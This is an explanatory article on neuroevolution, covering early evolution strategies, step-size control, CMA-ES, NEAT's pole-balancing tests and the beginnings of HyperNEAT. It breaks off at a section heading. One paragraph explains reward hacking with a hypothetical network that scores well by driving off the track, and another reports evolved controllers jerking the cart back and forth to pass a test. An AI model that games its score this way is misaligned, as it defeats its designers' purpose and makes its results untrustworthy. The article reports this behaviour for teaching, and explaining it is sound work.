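# Evolution strategies and evolutionary search for neural networks, from NEAT and HyperNEAT to self-modifying AI systems

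## What it means to evolve a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each one by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The network's behavior, such as labeling photographs or steering a simulated robot, depends on its weights and on which neurons connect to which. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to find such networks. The search makes many variants, scores each one on the task, keeps those that score well, and varies them again.

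Most engineers set weights using gradients instead of evolution. They define a measure of error and compute its gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for this, works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and computes all the slopes in a single pass. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

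This works very well, but it needs an unbroken chain of derivatives between the weights and the error. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it is a form of black-box search, meaning that the algorithm can evaluate a network without examining how it works inside. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on neuroevolution, describe random guessing as an extreme case of this approach, in which one keeps drawing random weights until some set happens to do the job. Evolution improves on this by basing each new guess on earlier ones that did fairly well.

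### The loop

The candidates under test at any one time form the population. A candidate's score is its fitness. Selection is the choice of parents from the population based on fitness. Mutation makes a random change to a parent's numbers, and crossover builds a child by taking some numbers from one parent and some from another. The children replace some or all of the old population, and each round of scoring, selecting and replacing is a generation.

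The textbook's example starts with 100 random sets of weights. The loop scores them all, keeps the best 20, uses crossover and mutation on those 20 to produce 80 new sets, and then scores again. *The Basics*, the book's second chapter, gives this loop as a few lines of code in which the search algorithm passes candidates to the task and receives only a list of scores in return.

Evolutionary methods differ in how they use candidates' scores. Keeping only a fixed top fraction, as in the illustration, tends to make the population converge quickly and lose diversity. Other schemes give weaker candidates some chance of reproducing, for instance by drawing small groups at random and taking the best of each. An evolution strategy (ES), in its best-known modern form, keeps a single central set of weights, scores many randomly perturbed copies of it, and shifts the centre according to the scores.

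### One generation by hand

Suppose a network with three weights controls a cart with a pole balanced on top. The network's inputs are the pole's angle, the speed at which the pole is tipping, and the cart's position. Its output is a push to the left or right. Fitness is the number of seconds before the pole falls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Fitness (seconds) |
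|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 12 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 31 |
| C | −0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 38 |
| E | 0.00 | −0.20 | −1.30 | 9 |

Selection keeps B and D. The best candidate, D, passes into the next generation unchanged, a precaution called elitism. Mutation produces three children by adding a small random number to each weight of a parent. Crossover produces a fourth by taking the first weight from B and the other two from D.

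| Candidate | Origin | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Fitness (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | unchanged | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 38 |
| F | mutated D | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 35 |
| G | mutated D | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 52 |
| H | mutated B | 1.20 | 0.34 | −0.56 | 27 |
| I | B crossed with D | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 44 |

Two of the four children are worse than their parents. The other two, G and I, are better than anything in the first generation and become the next parents. The procedure doesn't show why G balances the pole for longer. All three of its weights changed at once, so we can't tell from its score of 52 which changes helped, and one of them may have done harm.

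Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, applied nearly the same algorithm to networks with more than four million weights that played Atari video games. They left out crossover for simplicity. A mediocre player sometimes gets a good score by luck, a problem that does not appear in the toy example, so they tested each of the top ten candidates on 30 more episodes and kept the one with the best average unchanged.

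### When scoring copies is worth the trouble

The first reason to train a network without gradients is that usable ones may not exist. The rules of a game that ends in a win or a loss are not a smooth function, so they can't be differentiated. Neither can a network whose internal numbers can only be whole numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the current example of training a language model when the only signal is whether its final answer was right.

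The second reason is delayed reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects reward without being told which actions were correct. If the reward arrives a thousand moves later, a gradient method has to estimate how much each move contributed. This is called the credit-assignment problem, and it gets harder as rewards get rarer. Some gradient methods estimate the slopes from sampled play, so they do not need to differentiate the game, but their estimates can be very noisy. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) calculated that for a simple method of this type, the noise grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode. Their evolution strategy avoids this growth because it varies the weights and uses only the total reward at the end.

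Evolutionary search also spreads easily over many machines, since each copy of the network can be tested without waiting for the others. Salimans and colleagues ran up to 1,440 parallel workers that only had to send each other their scores, each a single number, because every worker had the others' random seeds and could use them to reconstruct their perturbations.

Evolving a network takes many evaluations because each test of a candidate yields only one number for the whole network, whereas a backward pass yields a slope for every weight. Salimans and colleagues needed three to ten times as much game data as A3C, a gradient-based method, to match its results on most Atari games. Such and colleagues gave their algorithm a billion game frames per run, compared with 200 million in the published results they used for DQN, another gradient-based method.

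Whether so many evaluations are practical depends on how hard each one is to run. Simulators produce game frames quickly, and the billion-frame runs took about four hours on one expensive desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. Running a million trials on a physical robot is much harder. Miikkulainen, in the encyclopedia entry *Neuroevolution*, calls this a crucial limitation because controllers usually have to develop in simulation, or against a learned model of the task, before anyone transfers them to the real system. Very large networks add another difficulty, because a straightforward evolution strategy needs a separate perturbation of every weight matrix for each member of the population. Sarkar and colleagues used a kind of perturbation that needs fewer computing resources and reached populations of more than a million.

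How well populations avoid local optima is also disputed. Gradient methods improve one solution step by step and can get stuck on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. Risi, Tang and colleagues argue in the *Introduction* that a population can escape because its members are spread across several optima at once and crossover allows long jumps between them. In the next chapter, they concede that in a simple genetic algorithm most of the surviving elite tends to drift to a local optimum anyway. A population therefore gives some protection only while it stays diverse, and selection keeps reducing that diversity.

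### What can evolve

So far only the weights have changed. Yao's *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999) reviewed work that also evolved architectures, learning rules, and the choice of input features. Miikkulainen adds activation functions (the simple function inside each neuron), the error measure, and whole learning algorithms.

Evolving the wiring means that a mutation can add or remove a neuron or a connection. Weights and wiring may evolve together, as in NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with minimal networks and lets them grow. Evolution can also be combined with backpropagation, so that evolution changes only the wiring and backpropagation trains each candidate's weights. Fitness is then measured as accuracy after training. This takes a lot of computation because every evaluation includes a full training run.

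A learning rule is a formula for changing the weight between two neurons while the network is in use. The classic example, Hebbian learning, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The change in weight is η·x·y, where x and y are the two activities and η sets the speed of learning. A genome for this rule needs to contain only η. According to *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of networks that evolve the ability to learn, the earliest experiments similarly had a person design the network and evolution tune the parameters of its learning rule. Selection then favours networks that perform well after some experience, regardless of how they performed at the start. The designer still has to choose whether offspring inherit what a parent learned (Lamarckian evolution) or only the parent's original genome.

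Finally, evolution can vary the training code itself. A candidate is then a program that trains networks, and its fitness is the quality of the networks it produces.

### Direct and indirect encodings

Mutation always acts on a description of the network, called the genome. The network built from it is the phenotype. In the pole example, the two were practically the same, a list of three numbers. This is a direct encoding, in which the genome lists every connection separately.

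A direct encoding lists every connection separately, so the genome grows with the number of connections. Fully connecting two layers of 1,000 neurons each requires a million entries, and with 10,000 neurons in each layer it requires a hundred million. Evolution must find the value of each entry separately, even when the task is full of repetition. *Indirect encodings*, the textbook's fourth chapter, gives the example of a four-legged robot. Knowing how to move one leg helps with the other three, but a direct encoding can't reuse that knowledge, so evolution must discover how to move each leg separately. NEAT uses a direct encoding, and the chapter reports that researchers have mostly applied it to small networks, in some cases with up to a few thousand connections.

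An indirect encoding stores a rule that generates the connections. In a made-up example, the neurons in both layers are numbered from 0 to 999, and the weight from neuron i to neuron j is a·cos(b(i − j)) + c. The genome is three numbers, a, b and c, which set all million weights in a regular pattern of stripes. One mutation of b changes the spacing of the stripes across the whole network. HyperNEAT evolves a small network that sets the weights, as this formula does. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used it in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* to produce working networks with over eight million connections.

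The motivation comes from biology. The human genome has roughly 24,000 genes and the brain has trillions of connections, so the genes cannot specify each connection separately.

The cosine rule's three numbers can describe only a tiny fraction of the possible settings of a million weights. If the task needs one connection that breaks the pattern, the rule cannot produce it. A richer rule can express more exceptions, but it also has more numbers to evolve. Miikkulainen notes that indirect encodings can be highly compact but that their solutions are difficult to optimise, and he leaves their full potential to future work.

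An encoding can be compact without being indirect in the useful sense. Such and colleagues stored their four-million-weight networks in a few thousand bytes by recording only the random seeds behind each mutation, but each mutation still adjusted every weight independently of the others. The encoding saved storage without giving the search a way to repeat a good pattern elsewhere in the network.

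### What the designer specifies

The designer of an evolutionary search mainly chooses the score, the encoding, and the operators that vary the genome, along with settings such as population size and mutation size. In the pole example, the designer scored each candidate by seconds upright, encoded it as a list of three weights, and varied the weights with small random additions and some crossover. The designer did not choose the style of balancing or the value of any particular weight, such as the 0.75 for candidate G's second weight.

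In larger systems this gap shows in behaviour. When Salimans and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated humanoid, some walked sideways and others backwards. They never saw these gaits with the gradient-based method they used for comparison. Evidently the score did not rule them out. Risi, Tang and colleagues count such results as a strength, and in the *Introduction* they recommend neuroevolution for finding solutions that are surprising and hard to reach by other means.

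The subject matters for AI safety because of the same gap. A score usually only approximates what its designer wants, and a search may raise the score in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. If the pole simulation failed to register a fall once the cart had left the track, a network could earn a high fitness by driving off the track. Gradient training has this problem too, since it also optimizes a score without specifying how to achieve it. But gradient training normally adjusts weights inside an architecture and a training program that people wrote and can read, whereas evolutionary search can also change the wiring, the learning rule and the training code.

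## Evolving weights, then wiring: from 1964 to NEAT

Evolution strategies began as a way to run wind-tunnel experiments. In 1964, three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted a machine that would find low-drag shapes by adjusting a flexible body in an air stream and measuring the result. They had to rely on measurements because no usable equations or simulations existed for the problem.

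Their test object was a plate made of six strips, hinged along their long edges. According to Rechenberg (2000), each of the five joints had 51 settings, two degrees apart, which allowed 345,025,251 shapes. The students folded the plate into an irregular zigzag and searched for the shape with the least drag. They already knew the answer, a flat plate, so they could tell whether a search method worked. Adjusting one joint at a time ended in an S-shaped fold that no single adjustment improved, and a method that estimated slopes got stuck there too. Small random changes to all the joints at once got past that fold.

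Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, give the whole procedure as two rules. The first is to change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. The second is to keep the new version if it is no worse than the old one, and otherwise to return to the old one. This procedure, with one parent and one offspring per generation, became known as the (1+1)-ES.

Schwefel then applied it to a nozzle for a jet of hot water that partly turns to steam. He built each nozzle from conical segments and let mutations duplicate or delete segments as well as change their diameters, so the number of variables evolved too. The genome in TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* begins with the number of segments before and after the narrowest point, followed by the list of diameters. The best nozzle had a strange shape, and engineers needed some time to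 understand why it worked so well.

Schwefel's 1965 diploma thesis compared the evolution strategy with gradient search theoretically. Estimating a gradient for n variables takes at least n + 1 measurements. *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies*, a summary of the thesis, reports that on a simple slope with two variables and steps of size s, the evolution strategy gained about 0.342s per measurement and the gradient method 0.333s. The gap widened as variables were added. This advantage was over gradients estimated by experiment, since backpropagation doesn't need those extra measurements. The summary also reports that with steps of one fixed size, the search could stop far from any optimum because every point within reach was worse. Schwefel concluded that step sizes had to vary continuously, and he proposed drawing them from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

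### One success in five

The remaining problem was choosing the step size. Almost half of tiny steps help, but each helps very little, while nearly all huge steps overshoot. Rechenberg called the useful range between these extremes the evolution window.

A simple model shows where it lies. Suppose fitness depends only on the distance R to the optimum in a space of N variables, and a mutation changes each variable by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The mutation moves the candidate σz toward the optimum, where z is a standard normal random number, and about σ√N sideways when N is large. By Pythagoras, the sideways movement increases the distance to the optimum by about σ²N/2R. The mutation therefore succeeds only if σz is larger than σ²N/2R, which means z must be larger than half of σN/R. The table follows from this condition.

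| Step size, as σN/R | Mutations that succeed | Average progress per trial, in units of R/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.07 |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

On a round landscape, progress peaks when about 27% of mutations succeed. Rechenberg also analyzed a very different landscape, a straight corridor with walls, where he found the best success rate was 18.4%. He chose one in five as a compromise, which reduces progress on the round landscape only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19.

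The rule works because the success rate falls steadily as steps get larger. The program can therefore use it to tell whether its steps are too small or too large for the window, and can measure it without knowing R. In the version Beyer and Schwefel describe, the program counts successes over a number of trials (N trials are enough if N is at least 30). If more than a fifth succeeded, it divides σ by a constant between 0.85 and 1, which enlarges the steps. If fewer did, it multiplies σ by the same constant. Without such control, the search stalls as it nears the optimum, because the best σ shrinks in proportion to R.

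The rule sets only one number, σ, and it assumes that sufficiently small steps succeed more than a fifth of the time. On a sharp ridge they may not, and the program then keeps shrinking σ until the search stalls. The table also shows that, even at the best possible step size, halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.4N trials, or 3.4 million for a problem with a million variables.

Schwefel and Rechenberg later let the step size evolve as well. Each candidate carries its own step size, σ, which mutates first and then determines how far the other variables move. Step sizes that tend to produce good offspring survive along with those offspring. Beyer and Schwefel warn that selection favors short-term success, so a step size that works well now may lead the population into a local optimum.

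### CMA-ES: which variables to change together

With a single σ, mutations have the same spread in every direction. Suppose that raising two weights together improves fitness slowly over a long distance, while raising either one alone ruins it. The good region is then a long, thin, diagonal ridge. Mutations have to be small enough to stay within the ridge's width, so the search moves slowly along its length.

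The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier set out in full in 2001, stretches and tilts the cloud. Each candidate is drawn as

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the current centre and N(0, C) is a random vector with covariance matrix C. The diagonal entries of C set how widely each variable varies. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly variables i and j vary together: positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

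In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) explains that the program ranks the candidates in each generation and moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, typically about half. Averaging itself helps because the selected mutations share a component that points toward better fitness, while their sideways components are mostly unrelated and partly cancel. Beyer calls this effect genetic repair and found that averaging μ parents can shorten the harmful sideways part by a factor of up to √μ.

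The program then updates C from the steps that the best candidates took. In a made-up example with two variables, C starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the two best steps are (1.0, 0.8) and (−0.6, −1.0). The products of each step's two components are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. If the update gives this average a weight of 0.2, the off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.14. The two variables now tend to move together, and after many generations of similar steps the cloud lies along the ridge.

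Because the minus signs cancelled in this calculation, the update records the line along which good steps lie but not which way the search is moving along it. CMA-ES therefore also keeps an evolution path, a sum of m's recent moves that gives older moves less weight. Back-and-forth moves cancel in this sum, while steady movement accumulates. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes how C is updated with one term from the best candidates and another from the path. A second path controls σ. If this path is longer than random moves would make it, the steps have been too small, so σ increases.

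On a bowl-shaped quadratic function, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With that C, searching a long narrow bowl is equivalent to searching a round one. Hansen says there is strong empirical evidence that C should approach this ideal but no rigorous proof. The method thus gets information about curvature using only a ranking of candidates.

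The difficulty is the size of C, which has d × d entries for d variables. With d = 1,000, that is a million numbers, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. With d = 1,000,000, a small network by present standards, it is 10¹² numbers, or 4 terabytes, while the network's weights fill only 4 megabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so a program can store just half of it, but that is still 2 terabytes. Drawing a single candidate from the full matrix also takes about 10¹² multiplications, and factorizing the matrix, which the program must do periodically, takes on the order of d³, or 10¹⁸, operations. Even with unlimited memory, the search would have to estimate half a trillion separate entries from the results of its trials.

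Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix solves the memory problem but discards information about how the variables are correlated. Most of the evolution strategies that researchers later used on large networks, including some natural evolution strategies, also discarded this information. Researchers are still developing CMA-ES for smaller problems, and *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a framework for its modern variants.

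### Three obstacles to evolving the wiring

CMA-ES tunes the weights of a network whose wiring somebody has already chosen. In the 1990s, researchers usually chose one layer of hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the outputs), included every possible connection, and found the number of neurons by trial and error. Many groups tried to evolve the wiring along with the weights, but it was not obvious that this helped.

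The best-known evidence on whether evolving the wiring helped was mixed. In 1996 Frédéric Gruau and colleagues solved the hardest pole-balancing problem of the time with Cellular Encoding, in which the genome is a program of cell divisions that grows a network, and they credited their success to the evolved structure. Three years later Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen used Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), a method with fixed wiring, to solve the same problem with a fifth of the evaluations. When ESP got stuck, it restarted with a different random number of hidden neurons.

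In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, the 2002 paper that introduced NEAT, Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that evolving a network's structure does help if the method deals with three obstacles.

One problem is crossover. Suppose one network has hidden neurons A, B and C, and another has the same neurons listed as C, B, A. Both compute the same function, because the order of neurons within a layer makes no difference. If crossover takes the first two neurons from one parent and the last from the other, the children are A, B, A and C, B, C, and each lacks a neuron that both parents had. This is called the competing conventions problem. A network with n hidden neurons has n! equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. When the parents' wiring also differs, their genomes may have different lengths. Some researchers gave up crossover altogether,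 including Peter Angeline and colleagues, whose 1993 GNARL system used only mutation.

New structure also tends to disappear before it becomes useful. A new connection starts with a random weight, and a new neuron changes a signal that the rest of the network depended on, so either usually lowers fitness at first. The network might be better after ten generations of weight tuning, but selection tends to remove it before then. GNARL added neurons with no connections, which did no harm, but some of them never became connected.

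The last obstacle is bloat. To ensure variety, most systems started from random networks of various sizes. These networks contained neurons and connections that had never proved useful but still added weights to the search. A designer can subtract a size penalty from the fitness, but the right penalty depends on how large a network the problem needs, which the designer seldom knows.

### How NEAT works

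A NEAT genome has two lists of genes. The node genes list the inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Each connection gene specifies the connection's start and end nodes, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number.

Most mutations in NEAT change weights, but two kinds change the wiring. One adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected neurons. The other puts a new neuron in the middle of an existing connection. NEAT switches off the old connection, gives the new connection into the neuron a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The signal passes through almost as before, so the network loses little fitness.

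NEAT uses innovation numbers to address the problem of competing conventions. Each new connection gene gets the next number from a counter kept for the whole run, and its descendants inherit that number. Two genes with the same number share an ancestral gene and describe the same connection, although their weights may differ. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.

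Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are inputs and neuron 3 is the output. The starting network has genes 1 and 2, for the connections 1→3 and 2→3. A mutation then inserts neuron 4 into the connection 1→3, switching off gene 1 and adding genes 3 and 4 for the connections 1→4 and 4→3. Two descendants of this network, parents A and B, each gain another connection. Parent A gets gene 5, for the connection 2→4. Parent B gets gene 6, which connects neuron 4 to itself and gives the network a simple memory. The weights and fitness values are invented.

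| Innovation number | Connection | Parent A (fitness 40) | Parent B (fitness 55) | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→3 | 0.7 (off) | 0.5 (off) | 0.5 (off), from B |
| 2 | 2→3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4, from A |
| 3 | 1→4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9, from B |
| 4 | 4→3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8, from A |
| 5 | 2→4 | 0.3 | none | none |
| 6 | 4→4 | none | 0.6 | 0.6, from B |

Genes 1 to 4 match, and the child takes each from a randomly chosen parent. Gene 5, which only A has, is disjoint because its number falls within the range of B's numbers. Gene 6, which only B has, is excess because its number is higher than any of A's. The child takes disjoint and excess genes only from the fitter parent, in this case B, so it gets gene 6 and not gene 5. A gene that is off in either parent has a 75% chance of being off in the child. The program never has to analyze what the neurons do.

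The numbers are also limited because they track ancestry, which is only a proxy for function. If two lineages separately evolve neurons that do the same job, in different generations, NEAT gives the neurons different numbers and treats them as unrelated.

To protect new structure, NEAT divides the population into species and lets networks compete mainly within their own. The distance between two genomes is

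δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D are the numbers of excess and disjoint genes, W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes, and N is here the number of genes in the larger genome. For genomes with fewer than 20 genes, N can simply be 1. In most of their experiments Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4, and the threshold for belonging to the same species to 3.0. Parents A and B have one excess gene, one disjoint gene and an average weight difference of 0.3, so δ = 1 + 1 + 0.12 = 2.12, and they belong together. If B then gained another neuron, and with it two more excess genes, the distance would be 4.12. With A as the representative of the old species, B would found a new one.

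NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species and allots offspring according to the species' total, so each species gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness, regardless of its size. For example, if an established species of 140 networks has an average fitness of 50 and a new species of 10 has an average of 40, the new species gets 67 of the next 150 places. This protection is temporary, because a species that goes 15 generations without improving can no longer reproduce.

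NEAT deals with bloat by starting every network with inputs connected directly to outputs and no hidden neurons. Mutations add structure, which lasts only if the networks that carry it do well. The aim is to keep the search space small throughout the run, and a small final network is a by-product. Starting this way depends on dividing the population into species, since without them the first additions would die out.

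### The pole-balancing tests

The main tests used a simulated cart carrying two poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. A network pushes the cart left or right and must keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps without leaving a 4.8-metre track. In the easier version, the network receives all positions and speeds. In the harder version, it receives only the positions and must work out the speeds from how those change, which requires connections that loop back.

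| Method | Wiring | Evaluations, speeds given | Evaluations, speeds hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | fixed | 307,200 | not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | fixed | 80,000 | not reported |
| SANE (evolves single neurons) | fixed | 12,600 | not reported |
| Cellular Encoding | evolved | not comparable | 840,000 |
| ESP | fixed | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | evolved | 3,600 | 33,184 |

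On the easier task, NEAT and ESP needed about the same number of evaluations, although NEAT's networks had at most four hidden neurons and ESP's fixed networks had ten. On the harder task, NEAT needed about a fifth as many evaluations as ESP and a twenty-fifth as many as Cellular Encoding. The solutions from all three methods generalized about equally well, succeeding from 286 to 300 of 625 new starting positions.

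NEAT's fivefold lead over ESP comes from restarts. ESP restarted about four times per solution, while NEAT never needed to. Stanley and Miikkulainen report that the two methods ran at similar rates once restarts were factored out. They conclude that NEAT is better at avoiding dead ends because its species explore several kinds of wiring at once. The comparison uses 20 runs per method. The figures for the other methods came from earlier publications that gave no measure of spread, so the reported statistical significance assumes that those methods varied about as much as NEAT did.

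Gruau and colleagues had noticed that a network could keep the poles up in the harder task by jerking the cart rapidly back and forth, without estimating the missing speeds. The task was meant to test that estimation, so they added a penalty for oscillation to the fitness function. NEAT used the same penalty. One network it evolved had a single hidden neuron connected to itself, which detected whether the two poles were moving toward or away from each other. This was enough to control the cart without computing either pole's speed separately.

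### Which parts of NEAT matter

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed the parts one at a time and repeated the easier task to find out which were responsible. The averages exclude runs that found no solution within 1,000 generations.

| Version | Average evaluations | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No growth (ten hidden neurons, fixed) | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting networks | 25,600 | 25% |
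| Random starting networks | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0 |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 |

Starting with small networks had the clearest benefit. Starting with random networks instead, while keeping species and crossover, made the search more than six times slower. Innovation numbers could not be tested separately, because both crossover and the division into species depend on them.

Without species, a population of minimal networks would have been stuck without hidden neurons, so that version also had to start from random networks. It should therefore be compared with the row below it. The averages barely differ, but the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, which is five failures instead of one in 20 runs. The no-growth row evidently shows that NEAT's way of searching weights works poorly with a fixed layer of ten hidden neurons. It is little evidence against fixed wiring in general,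 since ESP solved the same task with ten fixed hidden neurons in 3,800 evaluations.

Crossover, the reason NEAT needed innovation numbers, made the smallest difference. Without it, the search took about 54% more evaluations but still never failed. The difference was statistically significant over 120 runs, so crossover between different wirings can help, contrary to what Angeline and colleagues had expected. But most of NEAT's advantage on this task came from its other features.

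### One gene per connection

The solutions to these tasks had a handful of neurons. NEAT finds them quickly because it adds structure a piece at a time, but this also makes it impractical for large networks. At the mutation rates used for populations of 150, a genome had a 5% chance per generation of gaining one connection gene and a 3% chance of gaining a neuron, which adds two connection genes. That averages 0.11 new connection genes per generation. At that rate, a lineage would take about nine million generations to collect a million connections. Higher rates would reduce the number of generations, but NEAT would then add unproven structure faster than selection could test it.

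When a task has many inputs and outputs, even the starting network is large. A network that turns one image of 100 by 100 pixels into another starts with a hundred million connection genes, before evolution adds any hidden neurons. Stanley (2004) argues in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* that although a network that solves the task may exist, evolution may fail to find it in a space with so many dimensions.

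Two years later, Stanley wrote in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* that searching thousands of dimensions is prohibitive. The evolved Atari players later showed that this was too pessimistic for evolving weights alone, with the wiring fixed. The claim fits NEAT better, because NEAT has to discover each connection as well as tune it and, like any direct encoding, cannot reuse a pattern it has already found.

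In 2002 Stanley and Miikkulainen decided against indirect encodings, arguing that a rule for generating connections can bias the search in poorly understood ways. By 2006 Stanley thought such an encoding might be the only way to reach very large networks. He kept NEAT as the search method, but instead of evolving the network that does the task, he used it to evolve a CPPN, a small network of mathematical functions that generates a pattern.

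## HyperNEAT: a small network that specifies a large one (2006–2009)

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the genome holds about 10⁹ bits of information. A list of the connections among the roughly 10¹⁰ neurons of the human cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more. Listing every connection is feasible only for very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold up to 200 million.

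Learning could settle most of the cortex's connections after birth, so these figures alone don't prove that the genome describes the cortex in any detail. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that many animals don't have time to learn that much. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that genomes contain rules for wiring a brain, and such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

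Bodies and brains have many of the regularities that short rules would produce. The left side roughly mirrors the right, fingers share a plan but differ in size, and the columns of neurons in the cortex resemble one another without being identical. Stanley argued in 2006 that if every slight variation on a theme needed its own set of genes, the space of possible organisms would be too complex to search. He wanted an encoding in which symmetry, repetition and variation each required only a few genes.

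### Patterns without growth

Many earlier indirect encodings imitated the growth of an embryo. Some simulated proteins that diffuse and react, and others started from a single symbol and repeatedly applied replacement rules. Stanley proposed skipping the growth and describing the finished pattern as a function of position. A CPPN takes the coordinates of a point, such as x and y, and returns a number for that point, such as a shade of grey. Running it once for every point produces a picture.

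He thought growth could be left out because of how embryos develop. Early in development, chemical gradients form along the main axes of the body. In a fly, the head-to-tail gradient activates genes that divide the body into segments, each with its own internal axes. The gradients work as coordinates, and each stage of development derives new coordinates from earlier ones. A mathematical function can do this in one step. Feeding the output of one function into another replaces a stage of growth, and the order of the functions replaces the order of events in time.

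The choice of function determines the kind of regularity. A Gaussian, the bell curve e^(−x²), has the same value at x and at −x. If the rest of the CPPN receives x only through this function, the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other. A sine wave repeats, so whatever depends on it repeats too. Feeding a Gaussian into a sine produces stripes on one side that mirror those on the other.

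Variation comes from mixing an input that repeats with one that does not. For example, sin(2πx) equals 1 at x = −0.75 and again at x = 0.25, which gives two identical stripes. Adding 0.5x changes the values at those two points to about 0.63 and 1.13, so the second stripe is stronger than the first. Adding a small multiple of x to a Gaussian makes its symmetrical pattern slightly lopsided.

A CPPN connects such functions the way an ordinary neural network connects neurons, so NEAT needed only small changes to evolve it. When a mutation adds a node, NEAT picks the node's function at random from a set that includes Gaussians, sine waves and sigmoids (S-shaped curves). The measure of distance between species also counts how many functions differ.

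Stanley examined the patterns with programs that displayed a population of pictures and let the experimenter click on the parents of the next generation. Left-right symmetry appeared within three generations in all 20 runs. In one lineage, a CPPN with 17 connections produced the first picture that looked like a spaceship. Its descendants gained tail fins and a cockpit while keeping the symmetrical body, and the last had 38 connections. The program also gave each CPPN the distance of every point from the centre, and because that distance is already symmetrical, it may have made symmetry easier to find. Because a person chose the parents, the experiment could show which patterns the encoding readily produces, but not whether a search guided by a score would find useful ones.

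### From a picture to a network

A picture needs one value for each point, while a neural network needs one for each connection. A connection has two ends, so HyperNEAT gives the CPPN the positions of both. Gauci and Stanley (2007), in *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. The designer gives every neuron a position. This layout is the substrate. In the version they tested, the inputs form one flat sheet and the outputs another, with coordinates from −1 to 1 on each.
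2. For every pair of an input neuron at (x1, y1) and an output neuron at (x2, y2), the program runs the CPPN on the four numbers x1, y1, x2 and y2.
3. The program turns the CPPN's output, a number between −1 and 1, into a weight. If its magnitude is 0.2 or less, the two neurons get no connection. The program rescales larger outputs to magnitudes between 0 and 3 and keeps their sign. If this rescaling is linear, an output of 0.6 becomes a weight of 1.5, and an output of −1 becomes −3.
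4. The program runs the finished network on the task and scores it.
5. The score becomes the fitness of the CPPN. NEAT selects, crosses and mutates the CPPNs, and the program builds new networks from their offspring.

The third step needs a threshold because a smooth function is rarely exactly zero. Without the threshold, nearly every neuron would connect to every other, and the CPPN could not produce different wirings.

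The first step gives each neuron a location, which NEAT does not do. Gauci and Stanley (2010) explain in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks* that without locations, a gene for a connection between two neurons cannot relate its weight to the distance between them. Many tasks have a geometry that would help, such as the arrangement of squares on a game board or pixels in an image. NEAT receives the pixels as separate inputs, with no indication of which ones are neighbours.

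### Five neurons, then nine

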